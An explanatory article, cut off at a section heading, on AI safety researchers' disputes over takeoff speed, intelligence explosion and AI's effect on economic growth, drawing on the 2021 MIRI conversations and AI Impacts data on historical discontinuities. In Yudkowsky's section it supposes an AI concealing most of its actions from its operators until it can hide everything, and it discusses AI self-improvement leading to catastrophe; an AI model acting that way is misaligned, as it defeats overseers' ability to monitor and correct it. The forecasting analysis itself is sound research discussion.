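# Disagreements among AI safety researchers about takeoff speed and AI's effect on economic growth

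## What "takeoff" means and how the argument began

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a modest influence on the world to transforming it. Many AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it, think a takeoff is possible, but they disagree about its speed. Some expect a steep climb over several years, during which the world economy grows faster than ever before. Others expect life to look fairly ordinary until shortly before machines become far more capable than people. The best-documented argument is between Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend); Carl Shulman, who writes on the economics and risks of advanced AI; and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California.

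Human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about everything a skilled person can do at a computer, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, requires AI to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Tom Davidson's takeoff report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy requires a system that could readily perform about 100 per cent of cognitive tasks. The definition affects how fast takeoff appears, because anyone who declares AGI earlier will measure a longer takeoff from the same events. The researcher Ajeya Cotra makes this point in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, and suspects that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a weaker version in mind.

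An intelligence explosion is AI progress that accelerates because AI does the research that improves AI. A discontinuity is a single jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. If chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one was 1,000 points stronger than the previous best, that would be a jump of twenty years' progress. An intelligence explosion can happen without a discontinuity, because progress can accelerate smoothly.

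### Christiano's doubling criterion

"Fast" and "slow" are not much use without a measure, and Kokotajlo, in a note for the research group AI Impacts, found the criteria for a takeoff generally ambiguous. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* offered a measure based on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if it does not. He also expected output to complete an eight-year doubling before its first two-year doubling.

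A quantity that doubles in *n* years grows on average by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute; that is growth of roughly 3 per cent. Compare a sequence in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before:

| Doubling time | Average growth per year | Years elapsed at the end | Output (start = 1) |
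|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 9% | 8 | 2 |
| 4 years | 19% | 12 | 4 |
| 2 years | 41% | 14 | 8 |
| 1 year | 100% | 15 | 16 |

If the halving continued, the next doubling would take six months, the one after it three months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, because 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + ... = 16 years. The first ten, which multiply output by 1,024, would finish with less than six days left. The curve is a hyperbola, with output after *t* years equal to 16/(16 − *t*) times its starting value. Physical limits would prevent any real economy from following it to the end. But the curve is continuous until year 16, and it passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, since the four-year doubling ends in year 12 and the first one-year doubling begins in year 14. A takeoff can therefore be continuous and slow in his sense, yet still involve faster growth than any in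 economic history.

Any line between slow and fast takeoff is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose output grew by 10, 15, 20 and 25 per cent in four successive years and then by 100 per cent in the fifth. Output would have risen by about 90 per cent over the first four years, just short of a doubling, so the takeoff would count as fast, even though the change would have been obvious to everyone living through those years.

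Kokotajlo also applied the criterion to estimates of gross world product that reach far back into prehistory. He looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled within four times as many years. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years. The other case probably occurred in the preceding six millennia, around the beginning of agriculture, though records from that period are sparse. The Industrial Revolution did not qualify. A fast takeoff would therefore have a precedent, but a very old one that rests on poor data.

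Christiano's terms have caused a lot of confusion. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called a takeoff "slow" if it lasted decades or centuries, "moderate" if it lasted months or years, and "fast" if it lasted minutes to days. Bostrom would call much of what Christiano calls slow "moderate". The 2024 post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argued for "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because outsiders would hear "slow" and conclude that advanced AI was a long way off. The complaint is fair, but the older terms are still in use.

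### Three questions under one name

People who argue about takeoff speed often have different questions in mind. They may be asking whether AI progress will come in sudden jumps, how long it will take to get from human-level AGI to superintelligence (AI far beyond any human), or whether the economy will change before or after that step. An answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others.

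The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, rightly treats continuity and speed as separate properties. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. Davidson's forecast is similarly steep but doesn't require a jump. He expected about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a further year.

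Smooth progress on one measure can also have abrupt effects on another. To explain Yudkowsky's position, Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes society completely. The rate of improvement is the same in both years, and a historian who later found the right measure could plot it as a regular curve. Whether progress counts as continuous therefore depends on the measure, and two people can agree about the curve but disagree about how much warning anyone would have had.

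Bostrom used "takeoff speed" to mean how long it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence. Cotra finds both endpoints hard to pin down and prefers to measure progress in the physical world. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft would make in each calendar year if AI automated all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view that she describes in Planned Obsolescence, AI improves its own software so quickly that vastly superhuman systems appear within months, and technologies that would have taken people centuries follow in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI still improves AI, but the feedback loop is complete only once machines have also automated the physical work, including making the hardware. Even then, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects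 that most people who doubt the dangers of AI expect no takeoff at all.

Christiano's criterion concerns the order of economic events, without specifying dates, and does not directly measure what AI can do. The order could come out either way even if capability rose continuously. In Cotra's fast scenario, the cognitive ability of AI climbs rapidly but smoothly for several years while physical technology barely changes until near the end. Progress would look steep but steady to someone inside an AI company and sudden to someone outside. In her slow scenario, the physical signs appear before AI can fully automate science. Sarma and colleagues make a related distinction, listing the speed of capability gain and the speed of diffusion through society as separate sources of disagreement among forecasters. Some researchers object to gross world product as a measure of takeoff because it mixes the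 two.

### From Good to the 2021 conversations

The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean the argument purely as a warning. But he added that the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge included this proviso when he quoted the passage in *Vernor Vinge on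 the Singularity*, but Yudkowsky's quotation in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) ends just before it.

Good's argument gives a mechanism for takeoff but not its speed. A machine might need a week or ten years to design its successor, and each improvement might make the next one easier or harder to find. Most of the later dispute is about these two uncertainties.

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it in a long series of blog posts, with guest contributions from Shulman and James Miller. The posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), "foom" being their word for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can suddenly dominate most industries, and he asked whether an investor should believe the plan.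 The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that pursued the idea for years. In 1968 the team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing, decades before they were in general use. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never dominated any industry. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should escape the same constraint.

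Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not changed the most important component, the human brain. Science and writing had helped people think, but the brain itself had stayed essentially the same since before agriculture. An AI able to rewrite its own design would have no such fixed part. He compared the change to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly, but if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. He thought a self-improving AI would get nowhere below some threshold of ability and would take off above it. He also pointed out that hominid brains had grown fivefold over about five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

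Much of this disagreement was about where progress would happen, as well as how fast. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve itself and get far ahead of everyone else. He understood Hanson to expect many specialised AIs to trade skills and improve together, with the gains spread across a world economy that doubled much faster than today's, though he acknowledged that this might misrepresent Hanson's view. They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson relied on concepts from the study of economic growth, which researchers had tested for decades on other cases, and distrusted theories invented for an event nobody had seen. Yudkowsky replied that someone limited to concepts tested before humans existed would have struggled to predict humans.

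Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains running on computers. Machine learning advanced faster than brain copying, which made that part of his case less relevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano took over the gradualist side of the argument. In his 2018 essay, he moved the dispute to the years before superintelligence. He thought weaker AI would already have transformed the world by the time the strongest systems arrived, and the doubling criterion quantified that expectation.

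Yudkowsky answered at length in the autumn of 2021, when his institute, MIRI, hosted a series of chatroom conversations between its own researchers and others in the field. According to MIRI's index of the logs, he and Christiano discussed *Takeoff Speeds* on 14 and 15 September, Shulman joined a week later, and the last exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky ended in late November. In the index, MIRI describes Christiano as expecting steady scaling of existing methods and Yudkowsky as expecting a surprise. These one-line summaries come from Yudkowsky's own institute, but readers can check them against the logs, which were deliberately left almost unedited.

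### Why safety researchers care

Takeoff speed determines how much warning people get. Astral Codex Ten observes that in a gradual takeoff, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation is beyond repair. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level, learn from what goes wrong and win government support. In a sudden takeoff, the conventional view may still be that transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives, and the safety measures for the first such system have to work without having been tested on a comparable one. CeSIA gives a small present-day example of learning from failures. When users find a way to get a language model to break its safety rules, its developer can fix the flaw in the next version. This works only if there is a next version and the current one is too weak to do irreparable damage in the meantime.

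Speed also affects who holds power. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that if a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else. If progress is more gradual, rivals have time to catch up or bargain. But gradual progress also has a drawback for safety, because no single developer controls the outcome and a careful one cannot make up for the carelessness of the rest. Researchers who expect a sudden takeoff have reason to work out the technical details of a safe system now, while those who expect a gradual one have more reason to focus on the governments and companies that will have to manage a long, muddled transition.

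## What Christiano, Shulman and Yudkowsky each predicted

Christiano, Shulman and Yudkowsky agree that an AI far beyond human ability would change the world very soon after it arrived. They disagree about the years before that, including what an economist or an ordinary person would notice.

### Christiano: a worse version comes first

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano reduced his case to two premises: a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect on the world. If both are true, weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time AGI arrives. He thought this kind of argument had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

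Christiano argued that profit would lead companies to build a less capable AI first. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have raised half as much, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. Yudkowsky quotes this passage in *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), where he goes through Christiano's 2018 essay section by section before the two men debate it.

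The reasoning depends on having many competitors. When few people work on a problem, a newcomer with a large budget can leap ahead. Christiano explained DeepMind's sudden success at the board game Go this way. When he and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 23 September, he said that the more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that a big improvement will take a lot of work. He considered this an extremely strong pattern in large industries such as semiconductors and machine learning.

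In most of his 2018 essay, Christiano replied to arguments for a fast takeoff, and many of his replies had the same form. When others named a property that would make AGI suddenly powerful, he answered that a weaker system would have some of it first. AGI will improve itself, but a mediocre self-improver will come before a great one. AGI will spread through the economy much faster than today's AI, but systems that spread at intermediate speeds will come before it. Another argument is that AI becomes "universal" at some threshold, meaning that it could learn its way to any level of ability given enough time. Christiano replied that if universality is so useful, designers will accept slower and more expensive systems to get it early, so the first universal systems will be weak. He thought the best opposing argument was the gulf between humans and chimpanzees, but he doubted that it applied,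 because evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness.

In the 2021 debate, Christiano estimated how many years takeoff would last by asking how fast AI will be improving when its output in a field first matches that of people. He expected progress then to be about as fast as it was in 2021, unless research spending was growing much faster, and he estimated that AI would need about a year to become twice as impactful. At some point AI would make the whole research field, people included, twice as good at improving AI, so the next doubling might take six months and the one after it three. He offered these figures as illustrations, but if each doubling continued to take half as long as the one before, the whole series would take only two years.

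Christiano expected AI to be a huge business by then. He estimated that 2021 spending was about $10 billion on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected spending to reach trillions. He also expected Google and its peers to make up 10 to 20 per cent of the US economy, when Google alone was about 1 per cent. In an industry of that size, he argued, a world-ending prototype would not appear suddenly. If one system could improve itself explosively in a day, some system years earlier could have done so in a month, and the explosion would have started with that earlier system.

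He also said what would bring him closer to Yudkowsky's view. One possibility was that AI research spending might leap from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. Another was that people might refuse to use AI for AI research, or be unable to, and then one day become willing, in which case he thought a hard takeoff very likely.

### How confident Christiano was

Christiano told Astral Codex Ten that there was about one chance in three of a fast takeoff. He seems to have become less sure of a slow one since. A later comment under the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* is evidently his, because its writer recalls giving 30 per cent when he first wrote about the criterion. In it he put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40 to 50 per cent, but almost all of that probability was for takeoffs close to the line between slow and fast. He gave less than 10 per cent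 to the abrupt scenarios he called "teleportation".

The same comment includes a simple model of how progress can be smooth and still fail his test. In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1, while AI output starts the year at *a* and grows by a factor of *g* over the year. Total output doubles that year if 1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2).

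The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is roughly a tripling of AI output every year. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output equals human output. With human output set at 1, the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was 1.01. The total therefore nearly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only half of human output, and the total goes from 1.5 to 3. The takeoff is fast because the total rose by only about 50 per cent over the previous four years.

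Christiano thought AI's economic output was already growing faster than that. But he expected people and AI to depend on each other's work for some time, which would slow takeoff. Another commenter thought this dependence was too small to matter.

The outcome would also depend on how much revenue AI earned before it became transformative. Christiano considered a slow takeoff very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the outcome would depend heavily on how investors valued AI's future. He thought transformative AI most likely in the 2030s, and he suspected that people who couldn't picture a slow takeoff were expecting it in the 2020s. At any given rate of growth, an earlier arrival leaves less time for revenue to build up, so by his reasoning, someone who comes to expect AGI sooner should also think a fast takeoff more likely.

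### Yudkowsky: normal growth until a threshold

Yudkowsky mainly expected world output to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone. Christiano had described the fast-takeoff view as one in which growth leaps from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent. Yudkowsky objected that he had never predicted an economy like that, because nobody would be alive to take part in it.

Yudkowsky's prediction relies on a claim about minds and a claim about institutions. The first is that general ability has a core. Our ancestors acquired it while making hand-axes and outwitting one another, and it was enough to let humans build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky thought that the AI of 2021 lacked this core and had instead learned a vast number of shallow patterns from enormous datasets. In his view, once a system has the core, its developers can give it a hundred times as much hardware, and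 some of its thoughts can run thousands of times faster than a person's. It would then be better at designing AI than the people who designed it.

Yudkowsky saw no reason why a system with 95 per cent of the technology should have 95 per cent of the effect, or even 10 per cent. No cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year before it and handled a tenth as many transactions. Incentives can also change abruptly while ability rises smoothly. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts.

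Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny change in the multiplication factor makes an enormous difference to the result. The factor is the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the generation before. If it is 0.999, about one neutron in 22,000 is left after 10,000 generations, and if it is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. But we can't infer from this example how sudden the change would be in AI, because that depends on how long a generation lasts and how quickly the factor rises past one. A generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second, while an AI research project can take months. Yudkowsky guessed, by analogy with human prehistory, that mediocre self-improvement would come a month, or possibly an hour, before great self-improvement.

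In *Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), Christiano asked Yudkowsky why a self-contained population of AIs should make almost no progress and then suddenly make very rapid progress. He said one could measure how well AI systems improve AI without human help, and he expected that measure to rise continuously like any other.

Yudkowsky's better objection to the 2018 essay is logical. Even if a weaker AI comes first, it might come only five days earlier. Christiano's criterion is met only if a technology is broad enough to double the world economy over four years and nobody builds a fully general, self-improving AI in that time, even though everyone can see how valuable one would be. Christiano's estimate of a year per doubling is an answer to this, but it assumes that progress in AI has a measurable speed. Yudkowsky doubted that it did, and asked what anyone would put on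 the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress.

Yudkowsky argued that institutions slow economic improvement. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the delay was bureaucratic. Building houses is illegal in many places, and it would be illegal for an AI too. World output is also the sum of many things, and a breakthrough in one part of a production process is soon limited by the other parts. He therefore expected output to stay on its trend until an AI could bypass the economy, for instance by building self-replicating machines.

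Yudkowsky's two claims are independent. Someone could reject the idea of a core of general ability and still expect regulators to delay the economic gains, or accept that such a core exists and expect a boom before anyone finds it. If growth stayed flat while AI became steadily more capable, that would therefore support his claim about regulators but not his claim about a core of general ability.

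Yudkowsky also doubted that heavy investment would prevent surprises. The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor both came from small groups working outside the areas that received most of the money. He thought companies might spend a trillion dollars on AI and still overlook the design that mattered. Christiano described the disagreement as one between thinking in terms of innovation and thinking in terms of industry. He said early inventions are usually too poor to have much effect, and by the time they are good enough, an industry has formed around them. In MIRI's summary, he thought AGI technology already essentially existed in systems such as the language model GPT-3. On that view, the equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight had happened by 2021.

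Yudkowsky told Shulman that his view allowed but didn't require strange and powerful AI tools a couple of years before the end. He could also imagine AI companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry. This makes his view hard to refute in advance, as Christiano complained. Christiano said that if the two of them expected the same events until the final months, Yudkowsky couldn't claim those events as successes for his own theory.

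### Shulman: smooth progress, then less than a year

In the conversation *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), Shulman said that Christiano was right about discontinuities. He argued that on measurable tasks, hardware had improved very steadily and software fairly steadily, with no single year bringing ten years' progress. He also rejected the claim that regulation would block every large economic gain, because he could list many big industries, from warehousing to software, where the law left plenty of room for automation.

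Yudkowsky thought this was too optimistic. He said that governments and companies had failed to do many sensible things with the technology they already had, and he wanted a forecast that accounted for such failures. Shulman replied that the historical growth figures already reflected a normal amount of folly, and that AI would be powerful enough to have a large effect even if people kept making such mistakes.

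Yudkowsky then asked whether any events beginning soon would convince Shulman that he was living in Yudkowsky's world, if world output had not already risen clearly above trend three years before them. Shulman replied, "You may be confusing my views and Paul's." Yudkowsky said that predicting incredibly powerful technology sounded like predicting a long wait for AGI. Shulman disagreed, saying he thought broadly human-level AGI meant "intelligence explosion/end of the world in less than a year", but that a great deal of economic value was likely to "leak out" before then.

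The early value would come from systems that had poorer general intelligence than people but other advantages, such as far more experience than any person could accumulate. AI's economic effect would accelerate because later systems could manage their own deployment and would depend less on human co-workers. But Shulman also gave reasons why much of the effect might come late. The weaknesses that prevent AI from fully automating AI research would also hold it back in other industries. By the time AI could do most kinds of work, AI and hardware researchers would earn such high wages that much of the new capacity would go into the intelligence explosion.

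He thought Yudkowsky was adding an unnecessary assumption. In *More Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), he argued that the feedback from AI to better chips and software is enough to produce wildly accelerating growth, with a frantic scale-up at the end. A secret algorithm that caused an unprecedented leap just as this explosion was starting would be a "separate, additional miracle". Such leaps are rare, he argued, so requiring one at that moment makes Yudkowsky's scenario much less probable. He granted that unusually favourable stretches of progress, such as the one after neural networks moved to graphics chips, contain more than their share of milestones, but he thought most milestones still fall outside them.

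### Where Christiano and Shulman differ

Christiano and Shulman agreed that AI ability would rise without large jumps, that highly competitive industries rarely produce such jumps, and that investment in AI would keep growing. Both were also willing to predict the performance of larger models from that of smaller ones. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently. When Yudkowsky asked how independent their opinions were, Shulman said that Christiano had heard his arguments about brains and had come up with some of them separately, while the estimates about industries were his own.

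Christiano and Shulman differed most clearly on the economy. Christiano committed himself to an order of economic events, with the four-year doubling first. Shulman expected large economic effects before human-level AGI, but in his reply to Yudkowsky he distanced himself from the idea of an upturn three years ahead. In that conversation he gave no lead time of his own and no probability for the four-year doubling. He may have expected a slow takeoff by Christiano's criterion, but he didn't say so. In the discussion by Christiano and colleagues, Cotra mentioned that Shulman thought catastrophe more likely than Christiano did and had criticised Christiano for not being concrete enough.

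The 2021 exchanges show no clear disagreement between Christiano and Shulman about the speed of the explosion itself. Christiano said he would be very surprised if AI went from being far slower than people at improving AI to an explosion in under a year. Shulman was starting from broadly human-level AGI, a much later point. Christiano's illustrative doublings would take two years in total from the crossing point, but only one year from when AI had doubled the speed of research. His figures therefore give a period longer than Shulman's, about the same, or shorter, depending on where human-level AGI falls in the sequence, and neither of them dated that point in the other's terms.

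### The tests they proposed

All of them wanted observations that could tell the views apart before it was too late to matter. They came up with quite a few:

- Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky considered this hard to achieve but not impossible. He agreed that it would look much more like Christiano's world than his own, provided that AI had caused the growth and it wasn't a rebound from a pandemic.
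- Christiano expected income from Codex, a program-writing model that OpenAI released in 2021, to climb quickly to some starting level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky was willing to bet on a more jagged path but worried that competition would keep earnings well below the value produced.
- If an AI able to end the world could appear from nowhere, Christiano argued, then so should products worth $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky did not accept this, because regulators can block a product but not a superintelligence.
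- Shulman said that he would believe in Yudkowsky's world if he saw huge kinks in the loss curves for automated programming or for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Loss is a measure of a model's errors, and a kink is a sudden change in the slope of its decline. The cause would have to be a single local discovery with far more impact than the transformer, the design behind modern language models. More spending would not count.
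- Cotra suggested taking a basket of performance measures and betting on how many would break upward from their trends within two or three years.
- Shulman predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that the buyers would profit.
- Cotra asked whether good hardware and software researchers would come to earn $20 million a year. Yudkowsky said that the best or luckiest already did, but that base salaries at that level beyond those few would suit Christiano's view better than his own.

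These tests vary a lot in quality. The chip test hardly separates the views, since Yudkowsky also found rapid growth plausible, as long as the chips served profitable uses on the fringes of the economy. Shulman's kink test is better because it specifies a cause as well as an effect. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's. But he expected them to become more likely as the end approached and made no prediction for the next three years, so a few years without kinks would count only slightly against him. He also thought that a discovery wouldn't need to be much bigger than the transformer to cause a sharp drop in loss, so people could still disagree about whether a particular kink qualified.

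Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher in the conversation, gave a reason why they found it so hard to agree on a bet. He told Shulman and Yudkowsky that everyone present accepted that extrapolating trends was the right way to get a first answer, that choosing the trend required judgement, and that a change in underlying causes could break it. He said they disagreed about whether some single driver of impact, such as general intelligence, goes from absent to human-level or above with nothing in between. Christiano instead expected a long series of increasingly general skills with increasingly large effects. On Shah's account, both sides expect much the same events until the sudden transition Yudkowsky predicted, and by then there may be no time to collect on a bet.

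Yudkowsky and Christiano repeatedly struggled to find predictions to bet on. Each believed that his view described the ordinary world, so each planned to forecast the next few years by extending existing trends. In the comments under their debate, Yudkowsky summarized his story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply" and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. They eventually agreed on one bet, about a mathematics olympiad.

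Shah's point is sound but slightly overstated, because Yudkowsky had accepted both the kinks and the 10 per cent growth as evidence. An AI-driven boom would immediately be strong evidence for Christiano, but a year without one would be only weak evidence for Yudkowsky and even weaker evidence against Shulman, who did not commit to a particular lead time. Economic statistics are therefore a poor way to choose between Shulman and Yudkowsky, and the smoothness of AI's measured progress is a better one.

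The table gives their positions as of September 2021, except for Christiano's later probability.

| | Pace before human-level AGI | From there to superintelligence | Economic growth beforehand | Named test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Smooth; at the crossing point AI needs about a year to become twice as impactful | No separate figure; illustrative doublings of 12, 6 and 3 months | Output doubles over four years before it doubles in one; chance of the reverse 30%, later 40–50% | World output grows by 10% in a year because of AI |
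| Shulman | Smooth, with no unprecedented leap | Less than a year | Much value appears early, at an increasing rate; no lead time given | Huge kinks in loss curves for programming or Putnam problems, from one local discovery, would prove him wrong |
| Yudkowsky | Hard to predict; the core of general ability arrives late | Very short; perhaps a month or an hour from mediocre to great self-improvement | About 5% a year until the end, though some striking products are possible | Accepted Shulman's kinks as a sign of his own view and 10% growth as a sign of Christiano's |

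## Evidence from the history of technology and from evolution

Christiano claims that history supports his view, except for nuclear weapons, and AI Impacts spent several years collecting data relevant to that claim. Yudkowsky relies more on a single precedent, the evolution of human intelligence.

### Past jumps in technology

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Many came from readers and friends, some of whom hoped for a reward, and the researchers found others by searching online for pictures of abrupt-looking graphs. They then looked for measures of progress with usable data, such as the weight of cotton one worker could clean in a day. AI Impacts warns in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* that the sample is probably skewed heavily towards large jumps, because the researchers were looking for them.

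They expressed the size of each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the trend had been two units a year. A new record of 800 units represents 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. For a trend that grows by a percentage each year, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values. The researchers treated trends as linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else. They called a jump "robust" if it looked like a clear departure from an established trend.

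AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) reports results for 38 trends. Twenty of them contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Of the 88 such jumps, 39 were equal to a century or more. Most of those 39 occurred in data too sparse or noisy for a jump to mean much. Only 14 were robust, and ten events produced all 14.

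*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the enormous steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures.

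Several of these were of little use to their owners. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds, and the Paris Gun fired small shells inaccurately, to frighten Parisians. Grace found that 16 trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smooth where many people are trying hard to improve what is being measured. The support is only indirect, because Grace left open whether effort aimed directly at a measure makes its progress smoother.

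Other cases fit Yudkowsky's view better. The first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speed. But aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners. The record for crossing speed therefore jumped, even though aeroplanes had improved gradually. Grace points out that someone who followed rocket speeds in the 1950s could have predicted a similar jump when missiles gained intercontinental range. However, that forecaster would have known what range missiles needed, and nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI.

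Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the new ceramic appeared in 1987, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. She describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

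The size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fitted the earlier data better. Christiano's slow takeoff is also an accelerating curve, so someone who expected steady exponential growth might record a jump where Christiano would see the trend continuing.

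### Nuclear weapons

A standard measure of an explosive's power is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, explosives rose from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, an increase that would have taken about 5,600 years at the earlier rate of a quadrupling every thousand years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a jump of about 7,000 years, based on the group's own calculation.

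There is no such jump in the group's estimates of cost, which are in roughly 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, average including development | $111,000 |
| US plan of 2013 for 3,000 weapons | $400 |

The comparison favors conventional explosives, because their prices cover only the material, while the other prices cover whole weapons. Energy per dollar is also a poor guide to military value, because one aircraft could carry an atomic bomb but not 20,000 tons of TNT. Still, the figures are consistent with what Shulman said in his conversation with Yudkowsky. Shulman accepted that nuclear weapons were an extreme case of a jump, but said that the big gains in military power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and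 over the following decade. The planned weapons in the last row are about forty times cheaper per ton than an additional bomb would have been in 1946, but the table has no entries in between to show when the cost fell.

Shulman added that the country with the most money to spend had built the bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about $26 billion in 2014 dollars, and 90 per cent of that went on factories and on producing uranium and plutonium. In the discussion around *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one writer argues that this scale-up was part of the technological progress and that people are wrong to credit the suddenness entirely to physics. Another replies that forcing patterns onto history at all is a mistake.

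The history of nuclear weapons supports Yudkowsky's comparison of self-improving AI to a chain reaction less than one might expect. AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosive power to the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and doubts that the chain reaction was directly responsible.

The timing of the discovery matters more for AI. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally thought nuclear weapons impossible a few years before their use, and once people took the idea seriously, it seemed worth a significant share of national income. In AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace concludes that the weapons were already worth building by the time of the discovery. There had been no period in which a small industry could make feeble ones. The bomb is a good precedent for Yudkowsky's view if general intelligence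 depends on a principle that nobody has found yet, as he believed in 2021, but a poor one if the essential technology already existed by then, as Christiano thought.

### Chess, Go and Atari

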